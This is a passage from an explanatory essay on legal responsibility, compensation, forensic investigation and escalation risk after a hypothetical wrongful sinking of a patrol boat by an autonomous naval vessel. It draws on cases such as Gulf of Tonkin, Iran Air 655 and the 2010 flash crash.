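The ICRC accepts a low threshold for armed conflict but excludes force that results from a mistake, or from individuals exceeding their authority, unless the state endorses it. Under that approach, State A's first public statement could affect which body of law applies. If State A says within hours that the vessel should not have fired, the two states probably remain at peace. If it defends the sinking as lawful self-defence, it has endorsed the use of force, and it is easier to conclude that an armed conflict exists.

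An armed conflict would change the legal position of people who had nothing to do with the sinking. Any survivors rescued by State A's navy might be prisoners of war, entitled to protection under the Geneva Conventions. In peacetime, they would be shipwrecked sailors whom State A should send home.

### The view from each capital

Legal advisers in the two capitals would probably prepare arguments like these:

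| Question | State A's argument | State B's argument | More convincing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it State A's act? | The software fired without an order from anyone | The navy armed and activated the vessel | It was State A's act, unless someone else had taken control of the vessel |
| Was it unlawful force? | The boat approached fast and ignored two warnings | The crew had not attacked, and the vessel could have moved away | Probably unlawful, because State A could have avoided firing |
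| Was it an armed attack? | It was a frontier incident, and nobody intended to attack State B | It destroyed a government vessel and killed sailors | Open, since courts have left room for both answers |
| Did it begin an armed conflict? | No, it was an isolated mistake | Yes, one state's forces fired on another's | Probably not, if State A quickly disowns the shot |

State A cannot comfortably claim both that it fired in self-defence, which implies a deliberate act of state, and that the software fired by itself, which implies that State A did not want the shot. The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this immediately to the Security Council, so State A would have to choose between the two accounts before it had examined the vessel's records.

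State B also has a difficult choice. Calling the sinking an armed attack preserves its right to respond with force, but makes it harder for the government to explain to the public why it has not done so. It could instead call the sinking an unlawful use of force and demand reparation. It would give up little by doing so, because the necessity test already limits how it could lawfully retaliate.

Who owns the disputed waters matters less than either government might claim. If State A owns them, the patrol boat was intruding and State A could order it to leave. But intrusion alone is not an armed attack, and ownership would not have entitled State A to sink the boat.

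### Payment without an admission

A state responsible for a wrongful act must make full reparation. The commission's articles list three forms: restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, and giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or an apology. State A can replace a boat, but the families of a dead crew would have to rely on compensation and satisfaction.

Governments often prefer to pay *ex gratia*, as a favour and without accepting liability. The 1996 Iran Air settlement was paid this way and averaged about $250,000 for each Iranian victim. According to figures Crootof cites, the United States paid roughly $32 million to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and early 2007. Such payments reach some families sooner than a lawsuit would. But the government decides whether to pay and how much, and it need not explain what went wrong.

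Crootof suspects that states object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. Her example is the Treaty of Versailles, in which Germany accepted responsibility for the losses of the First World War. Germans called this the "War Guilt Clause" and saw it as a humiliation, although one could read it as a promise to pay damages. She therefore proposes a category of "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state must pay, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

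For autonomous weapons, Crootof favours strict liability, under which the state pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. This is partly because victims would rarely be able to prove which programmer or officer had been careless, and partly because the weapons remain dangerous however carefully a state uses them. Strict liability also gives the state a reason to consider how often it uses the weapons.

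To illustrate this last point, suppose that a wrongful sinking kills ten sailors, that State A pays the Iran Air average for each, or $2.5 million in all, and that each meeting with a harmless boat carries a 0.1% chance of wrongful fire. The expected cost is then $2,500 per meeting. A fleet that meets 250 harmless boats can expect to pay $625,000, and one that meets 1,000 can expect to pay $2.5 million. Under a negligence rule, State A would pay nothing in either case if its software met the required standard, so it would have no financial reason to send out fewer patrols.

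Crootof would let a state reduce its payment by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. State A would argue that the patrol boat's crew did this by ignoring the warnings, but it would have to prove that the crew had heard them.

### Mauri's "killer pays" principle

Mauri would use strict liability only as a last resort. He divides unlawful strikes in war into those that a state intended, those that it should have prevented, and false positives. Existing law covers the first two. He sees a real gap in responsibility only for false positives, and he argues that a treaty can fill it, so the gap is not a sufficient reason to ban the weapons.

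Mauri considers whether courts could fill the gap in state responsibility by interpretation. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible after a gunman killed ten people at a school, because the police had not taken away his weapon, even though they had not known of any real and immediate danger to the victims. A court could demand a similarly high standard of care from states that deploy autonomous weapons. Mauri finds this unsatisfactory because it stretches the existing rules and would bind only states that have accepted such a court's jurisdiction.

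Mauri's model for a treaty is the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground, where people have no part in the risk. If the satellite damages another spacecraft, the state is liable only for fault, because both sides chose to operate in space. Mauri's "killer pays" principle, adapted from the environmental rule that the polluter pays, would similarly require a state to compensate the victims of a false positive without proof of fault. He would also let victims apply directly to a claims commission or a national court.

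The precedent is not very encouraging. States have rarely used the space convention. The best-known case arose in 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid half of what Canada claimed, without expressly accepting liability under the convention.

Both proposals also concern armed conflict, but the patrol boat sank in peacetime. State B can already claim reparation for unlawful force, and if a mistake does not excuse a state, that claim is close to strict liability. But the claim belongs to State B's government, which might drop it in exchange for a trade agreement. The families would benefit from a treaty that let them claim for themselves.

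### Cost, deterrence and consent

Strict liability for autonomous weapons alone could encourage states to use weapons that make more mistakes. Suppose crewed ships make twice as many mistakes per encounter as uncrewed vessels, as in the earlier comparison, but State A pays automatically only for the uncrewed vessels' mistakes. It could then save money by sending the crewed ships. One solution would be to apply the same liability rule to both. Crootof leaves open whether states should eventually pay for all unexpected harm to civilians, but proposes starting with autonomous weapons as a test case.

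Compensation may also be a weak deterrent. A payment of $2.5 million is small beside a naval budget, and taxpayers pay it rather than the officials who approved the firing condition. State liability also does not answer Human Rights Watch's objection to penalties that condemn no individual, and it may add to the collective blame that the organisation hopes trials will help to avoid. Mauri proposes strict liability alongside responsibility based on fault. Under his treaty, a state that skipped testing would still be responsible for a wrongful act and could not simply treat compensation as a running cost.

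The greatest difficulty is getting states to agree. Crootof noted in 2016 that only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and that Britain was the only permanent Security Council member among them. Governments have also spent decades avoiding general rules on liability for environmental damage. Mauri concedes that the first countries to deploy these weapons might never join the treaty he proposes.

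Crootof replies that refusing liability also carries risks for governments. After a disaster that no one intended, the public would demand that someone be held responsible, and courts might stretch criminal law to meet that demand. A government might rather pay compensation than see its officers on trial. The argument is plausible for a shocking case with many civilian victims, but less so for one involving a patrol boat, where State A's public might support its own navy.

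A smaller agreement would be easier to reach. NATO members have long had rules for claims over damage that visiting forces cause in a host country. States A and B are rivals, but either could lose a crew because both send armed vessels into the same waters. They could agree in advance that each will compensate the families of anyone its uncrewed vessels wrongly kill, without deciding who owns the sea or admitting an unlawful act.

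## How investigators establish who fired first

In the patrol-boat example, we are told that State B's crew never fired, but real governments would not have that fact at the start. State A might claim that the boat fired first or was about to, and State B might deny that its crew ever came close to firing. Investigators would begin with a log held by State A and a wreck on the seabed.

### What an inquiry has to reconstruct

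Investigators need to establish:

- the order of events, from the boat's turn and the two warnings to each round fired
- the firing condition in force that night, which may differ from the one the ministry approved
- the sensor data that met the condition
- the software version, because an update can change how the vessel classifies a boat without any change in the rules
- the last human act before the shot

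Investigators can easily misidentify the last human act. The watch officer did nothing for twenty seconds, so the last act seems to be the naval commander's activation of the vessel six days earlier. But if a technician ashore changed a radar setting on the fourth day, that came later and may matter more. Aviv Bar Zohar (2026), in *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?*, argues that investigators should look for the last *meaningful* human decision, because formal approval means little if the operator lacked the time or information to make a considered choice.

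### What the records can show

| Record | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and video | Speed, course and range before the shot | A false radar track can look like a real one, and cameras see little at night |
| Weapon and software logs | The software version, the tests the boat met, the time of each round | State A holds the only copy |
| Communications | Warnings, orders and alerts | A recorded warning doesn't prove that the crew heard it |
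| Wreckage | Whether the boat's gun had fired and its radio was on | Whoever raises the wreck first controls it |
| Satellite images | Where both craft were | Satellites pass at intervals and will probably miss the shot |
| Outside witnesses | An account from neither government | They may be far away, and sound can mislead them |

When the two sides' shots are timed by different clocks, the time stamps establish who fired first only if the gap between them is larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together. Suppose the patrol boat had also fired. State A's log records the vessel's first round at 02:14:09, and State B's base, listening on an open radio channel, records the boat's first round at 02:14:06. If each clock could be wrong by two seconds, the boat may have fired up to seven seconds before the vessel or up to one second after it. Investigators can correct for the difference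 between the clocks if both sides recorded the same event. For example, if State B's base also picked up the vessel's second warning, investigators can compare the two times recorded for it.

Even an honest witness can get the order wrong. For example, a fishing crew 300 metres from the patrol boat and 1,500 metres from the vessel would hear a shot from the boat after about 0.9 seconds and one from the vessel after about 4.4 seconds. If the boat returned fire two seconds after the vessel's first round, the crew would hear the boat first.

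State A's firing condition is a fixed rule, so a complete log would contain the boat's speed, course and range, and its failure to reply. A learned classifier might leave only a score, such as "hostile, 0.93". As Bo and colleagues explain, people can see such software's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it turns one into the other. Investigators could rerun the same version, changing one input at a time, which would show what the score depended on, but not why training had produced that dependence or whether the designers should have noticed it. Bo and colleagues expect it to become harder to distinguish a design defect from a user's malice or a state's systemic negligence.

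### Spoofing and denial

If somebody feeds a sensor false data, the log will record that data accurately, and investigators can detect the deception only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as a camera or State B's own radar. Some tricks leave no trace in the weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An examiner with only the drone's code could not tell why it had hit something other than a tank.

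Because spoofing is possible, State A can also claim that a hacker caused the shot, and State B cannot disprove this without the vessel's records.

A government may also deny that a weapon acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes a 2021 United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology. Autonomy may be only a setting on a remotely operated weapon, so outsiders often have to rely on indirect signs. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more drones than operators could plausibly control. But a large group of drones may just be following routes programmed before launch.

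### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox*. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, USS *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack, and the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in response. Hanyok concludes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that there was no second attack. He was a historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and he used its files.

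The crews were expecting an attack, because a US listening post had warned that one was imminent. At 21:34 the *Maddox*'s radar picked up a contact 9,800 yards away, closing at nearly 40 knots. At 6,200 yards it seemed to turn sharply, and the crew concluded that a boat had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese tactics called for launching from under 1,000 yards. Both ships began to swerve. At each change of course the *Maddox*'s sonar operators reported more torpedoes, but they were hearing turbulence from the ships' own propellers reflecting off the rudders. The *Turner Joy*, whose sonar detected no torpedoes that night, fired over 300 rounds at contacts that appeared for a few sweeps of the radar and vanished. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

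Radar and sonar seemed to confirm each other, but the sonar reports were not independent evidence. The ships were dodging torpedoes inferred from the radar, and the sonar picked up the noise they made doing so. State A's firing condition has a similar weakness. Three of its four tests use the same radar track, and the fourth is met when the contact does not answer a radio warning. A false contact never answers, so it could meet the entire condition if it appeared to move fast enough on the right course.

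Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported his doubts within an hour of the supposed battle. President Johnson approved the air strikes within three hours of its end. His officials then looked for confirmation and found it in an apparent North Vietnamese after-action report. According to Hanyok, NSA analysts had combined two unrelated messages into one translation, and the decrypted Vietnamese text has since disappeared. The earlier warning also came from a misread intercept, which named no target and which a navy station in the Philippines thought was about refuelling a damaged boat. The NSA's summaries left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, which showed the North Vietnamese salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

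The NSA held most of the evidence that could have corrected its own mistake about a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001, and according to History News Network, senior NSA officials tried to block its public release before the agency relented. The NSA released nearly 200 documents in 2005 and 2006, more than four decades after the event (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008). The agency's policy director found the case against a second attack convincing (NSA, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery*, 2005) but criticized other statements in the study, and Hanyok answered that criticism in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

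### Japan and South Korea, December 2018

Better recordings do not necessarily end a dispute. Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft on 20 December 2018. Nobody fired, but a radar lock is a sign of hostile intent, and it is the sign State A's programmers considered and dropped.

South Korea said the destroyer had been using a search radar to help a North Korean vessel in distress, according to The Diplomat's *Japan Releases Audio of Alleged Radar Lock-On Incident With South Korean Warship* (2019). It also accused the aircraft of flying low in a threatening way. Japan's Ministry of Defense released *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2018) with footage that, in its view, showed the aircraft at a safe height and distance. South Korea then released its own video.

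In January 2019 Japan added an 18-second sound recording. The reference material for the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019) explains that a search radar rotates, so an aircraft receives its beam in periodic pulses. A fire-control radar stays pointed at its target and produces a continuous, intense signal. The two signals sound different when converted to audio.

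A genuine recording could therefore reveal the kind of radar, but the sound alone did not show which ship had sent the signal or when. Japan's Ministry of Defense had also processed parts of the recording "for information security". Publishing the raw data would presumably have shown others what Japanese receivers can detect. South Korea could have published its radar's logs, but that would have exposed similar secrets of its own. Each government instead asked outsiders to trust material it had selected.

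Japan and South Korea met in Singapore but still disagreed about whether the destroyer had used its fire-control radar. In 2024 their defence ministers agreed on measures to prevent a repeat without settling what had happened. Both countries are US allies, so they had more reason to believe each other than States A and B would.

### How examiners read the Zaporizhzhia drones

In Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, examiners wanted to know whether a person had chosen the target. Ukrainian air defenders had detected no radio traffic from the drones. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, commanders then suspected full autonomy because the drones had small computers and no antennas. Specialists later read the code, which listed the kinds of object to attack, and found terrain images for navigation.

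Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. Kallenborn, writing the year before the strike, considered it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone had no means of receiving remote input. A drone without an antenna nearly meets that description, but Russia also flies drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, so examiners have to rule out a cable too. Kallenborn regards an AI chip as inconclusive, because it may only help a drone steer towards a target that a person picked. The absence of a chip would be strong evidence against autonomy.

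A drone with no operator might still be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The best evidence against this is code for recognising types of object, which a drone sent to fixed coordinates would not need. But the code only shows what the drone could do. Proving that it selected its own target that night would take a log or camera images from its last seconds.

Nvidia identified its computers from photographs, which corroborates Ukraine's evidence about the hardware, but the evidence about the software rests on Ukraine's word alone. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another recovered drone of the same type with no antenna and a different computer board, so examiners cannot assume that what they learn from one wreck applies to another.

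Investigators were also lucky that the computers' memory was readable. Kallenborn warns that military drones may use encryption or self-destruct to keep investigators out. Russia could probably have encrypted these computers easily, and its engineers now have a reason to do so.

### Recorders that reveal tampering

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a recorder that would not depend on luck. They designed it for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, under which states would have to show that a person had ordered each attack by an uncrewed weapon. It would work like this:

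1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the record, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command to engage.
4. An international body collects the hashes during inspections, while the state keeps the records.
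5. After a disputed attack, the state hands over the record and the body checks it against the hash.

A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time. The command could have caused the shot only if the console's time stamp is earlier than the weapon's. This check works only if the difference between the two clocks is smaller than the delay between command and shot.

State A's vessel had no engagement command to record, but a similar device could seal the vessel's firing condition at activation and after every change, along with its sensor data and software. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists hashing as one way to protect a system's code from tampering after an inspection.

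A matching hash proves only that nobody altered the record after the device sealed it. The seal would still be valid if the radar data were false. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves in an attack. For those weapons, he suggests sending the data to the control station just before the strike, which would not work for drones with no radio link. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

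Investigators would also need records from before the patrol. According to Bo and colleagues, Britain has said there should be an auditable trail of who decided to field a weapon and how they judged its suitability. State A would then need to keep the ministry's approval and the test reports from eight months earlier, as well as the data from the patrol.

### Secrecy and outside inquiries

State A has good reason not to disclose its firing condition to State B, whose boats could then approach just below the speed threshold. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that hit mines off Albania, Britain also kept military information secret by refusing to produce its naval orders. The International Court of Justice declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. It also held that when a state has exclusive control of the territory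 where the harm occurred, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. State B could argue that the same rule should apply when State A controls all the logs.

Altmann replies that states would keep the data themselves until it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months. The outside body would hold only hashes, and a thief would learn nothing useful from them.

A rival could recover a few predictable settings from their hash by trying every combination, which it could not do with a long video. If it considers 100 possible speeds, 100 distances of closest approach, 100 ranges and 10 warning intervals, there are 10 million combinations. An ordinary computer could probably hash them all within a minute and find the match. State A can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the settings before hashing them.

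Someone still has to open the record, but a neutral examiner could read the firing condition in confidence and publish only whether the boat had met it. A zero-knowledge proof could go further, because it lets one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. State A might use one to prove that the sealed radar track met the sealed condition.

States can therefore verify a record without publishing it. But State B also wants to know whether the condition was reasonable, and confirming that the boat met it does not answer that. The examiner would have to judge the condition too, perhaps reporting, without revealing the numbers, that the tests never included a fast, silent and harmless boat. State B would then have to trust the examiner's judgement as well as the arithmetic.

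Bo and colleagues list existing international bodies that could investigate: the International Criminal Court, the International Court of Justice, a standing fact-finding commission and temporary UN inquiries. Outside investigators generally depend on the state concerned to share its evidence, unless a binding Security Council decision compels it to. Most of these bodies deal with war or human rights rather than peacetime clashes between two navies.

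An older model for such clashes is the inquiry into an incident in October 1904, when Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British trawlers, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia referred the dispute to five admirals, three of them from other countries, who reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid compensation. The inquiry worked partly because both governments wanted a way out of the crisis. States A and B could prepare for a similar inquiry by asking a country they both trust to hold their hashes now. Altmann suggests a similar intermediary for the period before any treaty exists.

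### What State A could prove

State A would be claiming self-defence, so it would have to prove the facts that justified firing. Its own log is also the best evidence that the patrol boat never fired. Sealing the log would prevent State A from inventing a first shot by State B. This is one reason a government might prefer not to install the recorder.

The table assumes that the vessel returned to port with its logs intact.

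| State A's claim | With ordinary logs | With sealed records |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel sent two warnings | Yes, if another ship or a shore station recorded them | Yes |
| The boat came fast and close | Only if State B's radar or another outside source agrees | Probably, unless the radar data was false |
| The boat met the firing condition in force | No, because State A could have rewritten the condition afterwards | Yes, to an examiner whom both states trust |
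| The watch officer had twenty seconds and did not intervene | Only on State A's word | Yes, if the console was sealed too |
| Nobody hacked the vessel or fooled its sensors | No | No, though a matching track from State B would make spoofing unlikely |
| The crew heard the warnings | No, though the wreck might show whether the radio was on | No, for the same reason |
| The patrol boat fired first | No | No, and the records would show that it did not fire |
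| The crew intended to attack | No | No |

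## How automated fire can cause inadvertent escalation

State B's government would have to respond to the sinking of its patrol boat long before any examiner looked at State A's records. It might protest, send more boats or fire on the next uncrewed vessel it met. Neither government wants a war over this stretch of sea, but they could end up in one if each keeps responding to what it sees as the other's aggression.

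### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

A conflict escalates when one side's action crosses a limit the other considers important. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, takes this idea from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke. On their account, the size of an action matters less than whether it crosses a limit both sides recognised. If nobody has died in the dispute between States A and B, the first death would cross such a limit. A collision that sank a boat without hurting anyone might be easier to forgive than a burst of gunfire that killed one sailor.

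Escalation can come about in three ways:

- **Deliberate:** State A orders its vessel to sink a patrol boat in order to frighten State B out of the area.
- **Accidental:** A software fault fires the gun although no boat has met the firing condition.
- **Inadvertent:** State A sends out the vessel only to defend its patrols, the vessel follows its rule, and State B takes the result for an attack.

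Escalation is inadvertent when people give every order on purpose but do not foresee or intend the escalation that results. The political scientist Barry Posen made the idea well known in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a book about a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. He worried that conventional attacks on Soviet air defences and submarines would also weaken Soviet nuclear forces. Soviet leaders might then use those forces before they lost them, even though NATO was only trying to win the conventional war.

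Better testing can prevent many accidents. It does less against inadvertent escalation, because the weapon is doing what its owners told it to do.

### The fear of being hit first

Two sides that both want peace may still shoot at each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

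Fear of an attack can make one more likely. Under the earlier threshold, firing has the lower expected loss only when the chance of being attacked exceeds about 9%, so a captain who sees a 5% chance that the other ship wants to attack should hold fire. But the other captain may also shoot out of fear. If that possibility adds five percentage points, the chance of being attacked reaches 10%, and the first captain should fire. The other captain can reach the same conclusion, although neither has become more hostile.

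Standing rules can reduce this fear or make it worse. State B's captains have no reason to shoot early if they are sure that State A's vessel never fires first. But if they suspect that it fires in response to hostile intent, using criteria they don't know, they may decide to destroy it before they come within its range.

### A false engagement that looks like policy

When a foreign warship fires, the other government has to guess whether the ship's government intended it to. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) that this was always difficult with human crews. Autonomy makes it harder, because the weapon may have done something no person intended, even without a malfunction.

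The Forge gives Iran Air 655 as an example of such a misreading. The United States called the shooting a mistake, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The misreading led to lasting bitterness, but the case is weaker evidence of escalation, because no wider war followed and Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later.

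The obvious way to limit escalation is for State A to telephone State B within minutes and admit that it had not wanted the patrol boat sunk. It could use a hotline like the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

But a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. Scharre makes this point about the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet officers could have asked Washington whether it had launched missiles. The answer would have been useless, because a government that had launched them would have denied it. State A therefore needs to support its statement with an action that would hurt it if it were lying. It could disarm its other three vessels where State B can see them, since a government planning further attacks would want to keep them armed.

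CNAS also considers marking weapons with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. A State B captain who knew that software was steering the vessel might keep further away from it. But governments could use false markings, and many weapons can change mode with a switch. Outsiders may also misunderstand an accurate marking, since even trained crews have misunderstood their own weapons' mode. An aggressor could also order an attack by a vessel marked as autonomous and then blame the software.

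### Two firing conditions that set each other off

Now imagine that State B also sends out uncrewed craft. Both sides then have an automated trigger, meaning that a detected event starts a military response without a fresh human decision. Each government has programmed its craft to act only in defence, and this happens:

1. State B's craft approaches State A's vessel to identify it, as a patrol boat would.
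2. At 1,500 metres, State A's vessel trains its gun on the craft and sends two spoken warnings, which the craft's software cannot interpret.
3. State B's craft classifies the trained gun as hostile intent. It speeds up to 30 knots to bring its own shorter-range weapon within reach.
4. The craft has now met all four of State A's tests, and State A's vessel fires.
5. A second State B craft classifies the shot as a hostile act and fires back.

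Every component worked. Each side's unaltered log would show the other side making the first threatening move, because State A's vessel recorded an approach and State B's craft recorded a gun pointing at it.

Neither government could easily have found this problem in testing. Scharre observes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so each side tests its craft against a guess about how the other's will behave. Software that learns would be even harder to predict. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, points to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go and then beat an earlier champion program 100 games to nil, partly with strategies that experts had never seen.

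Simple software can escalate too. Leys also mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a textbook about flies up to $23.7 million. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out why. One seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price, but together they raised both prices by about 27% in every cycle.

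A rule that allows fire only after a hostile act would have prevented the naval exchange. CNAS calls this a "shoot-second posture". If both sides adopt it, neither side's weapons fire first. A government could also announce it alone, by saying that its vessels will fire back if fired on.

Leys would go further for swarms, groups of drones that operate together. A swarm patrolling a disputed border might detect a missile that will destroy 5% to 10% of its drones. Under his rule, the drones could dodge, but they could not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile had exploded. This is because the swarm can keep operating after that loss, and a hit is much easier to prove afterwards than a predicted one. He makes an exception where waiting would endanger human life.

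Under a shoot-second rule, a single vessel may not survive the first hit, which is why Leys limits his rule to swarms. Software can also be wrong about whether a hostile act has occurred. The destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported torpedoes that nobody had fired, and a vessel under a shoot-second rule might have fired back at nothing. Waiting for actual damage reduces this risk, but a third party could still cause a fight by shooting at the vessel from a fishing boat. The exception for human life also makes the rule less reassuring, because if State A's vessel may fire early when it is escorting a troopship, State B's captains have to work out whether it is escorting one.

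### Ninety seconds of replies

How far an exchange goes before anyone can stop it depends on how many replies each shot provokes. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate for real weapons. Suppose each shot provokes on average r shots in reply. One opening shot then leads to r replies, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

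If each shot draws an average of r = 0.9 shots in reply, the exchange dies out after an average of 10 shots. If r is above 1, each round of replies is on average larger than the one before, and the shooting grows until something else stops it.

If each reply takes 5 seconds and people halt the exchange after 90 seconds, there is time for 18 rounds of reply. The expected total is (1 − r¹⁹)/(1 − r) shots, which is about 9 at r = 0.9 and about 51 at r = 1.1. The table shows the totals for other delays.

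| Average replies per shot (r) | Halt after 30 seconds | Halt after 90 seconds | Halt after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 51 | About 3,300 |

The vessels would run out of ammunition long before firing 3,300 shots, but a five-minute delay is realistic. After the *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet in 2024, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost that long. The delay matters little when r is well below 1, but it largely determines how bad the exchange becomes when r is above 1.

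A navy may not be able to tell whether r, the average number of replies each shot draws, is above or below 1. If the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of exchanges die out by themselves even at r = 1.1. Officers could watch several skirmishes die out and wrongly conclude that the next one will too.

In this model, one state can stop the escalation without the other's agreement. If State A's weapons fire a shots for each one they receive and State B's fire b, the number of shots changes by a factor of a × b each time both sides respond. Suppose State B's weapons fire two shots for each one they receive, and State A's fire only 0.4. The product is 0.8, so the exchange dies out, but only because State A returns less fire than it takes.

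Scharre would prefer to have a person approve each engagement, acting as a circuit breaker between one shot and the next. The Patriot crews in 2003 did not prevent the first mistakes, but they could halt the system afterwards. In the model, if a person needs 60 seconds to approve each reply, only one round of replies fits into the 90 seconds, and the expected total at r = 1.1 falls from 51 shots to about 2.

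A crew facing an incoming missile has less than 60 seconds to respond. One compromise would be to let a weapon shoot down missiles automatically but require a person to approve any fire at the craft that launched them. Destroying a missile kills nobody, so it gives the other side less reason to fire back. However, the craft may launch another missile while the person is deciding.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

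The most common comparison for a runaway exchange of fire is the Wall Street "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost about 9% of its value, most of it within minutes. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the market lost about $1 trillion. It recovered most of the loss by the end of trading that afternoon.

US regulators traced the crash to an automated program that sold a large number of futures contracts in 20 minutes, a sale that would normally take hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, then passed the contracts back and forth as prices fell. Scharre stresses that this explanation is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers found several causes. The high-frequency programs seem at least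 to have made the crash worse, and frightened investors made it worse too by selling.

A safeguard at the futures exchange helped to end the 2010 flash crash by stopping trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

The comparison with markets fails here because a market has a common authority that can stop everyone at once. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but deaths cannot be undone. Unlike a pause in trading, which treats buyers and sellers alike, a pause in fighting favours whichever side has just seized something.

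The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty to make up for the lack of central control. States would agree on a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon would pause or reduce offensive action while surveillance continued. One objection is that an aggressor might stay just below the limit and take what it wanted. The Center replies that the measure could include subtler forms of aggression, and that losing a skirmish is better than starting a war.

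Each state would run its own circuit breaker on its own data. If State A suspected that State B had disabled its breaker, State A would have a strong reason to disable its own.

The comparison also overstates the danger in one way. Trading programs could keep passing contracts to each other indefinitely, but an armed vessel has limited ammunition, and people still have to decide whether to send more ships or bomb a port. CNAS expects that humans would control the response to an incident in most cases. An automatic exchange of fire is therefore more likely to kill sailors and cause a crisis between two governments than to lead to war.

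### Peacetime rules left in force in a crisis

The firing condition of State A's autonomous weapon stays the same when relations with State B get worse. A human captain would notice the change and, according to CNAS, could follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A government that relies on an autonomous weapon in a crisis limits its own options.

Permission to fire that had been granted earlier could have caused escalation on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. US warships were dropping practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The crew had been unable to reach Moscow for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. According to Leys, the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had permission to use them without asking Moscow. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe they were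 under attack and refused his consent. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing, but the explosions would have met the firing condition of an automated weapon set to treat nearby explosions as an attack.

Orders can also outlast a war. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, about two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. An autonomous weapon without a radio link could likewise fire after a ceasefire, even if everyone in both countries knew about it.

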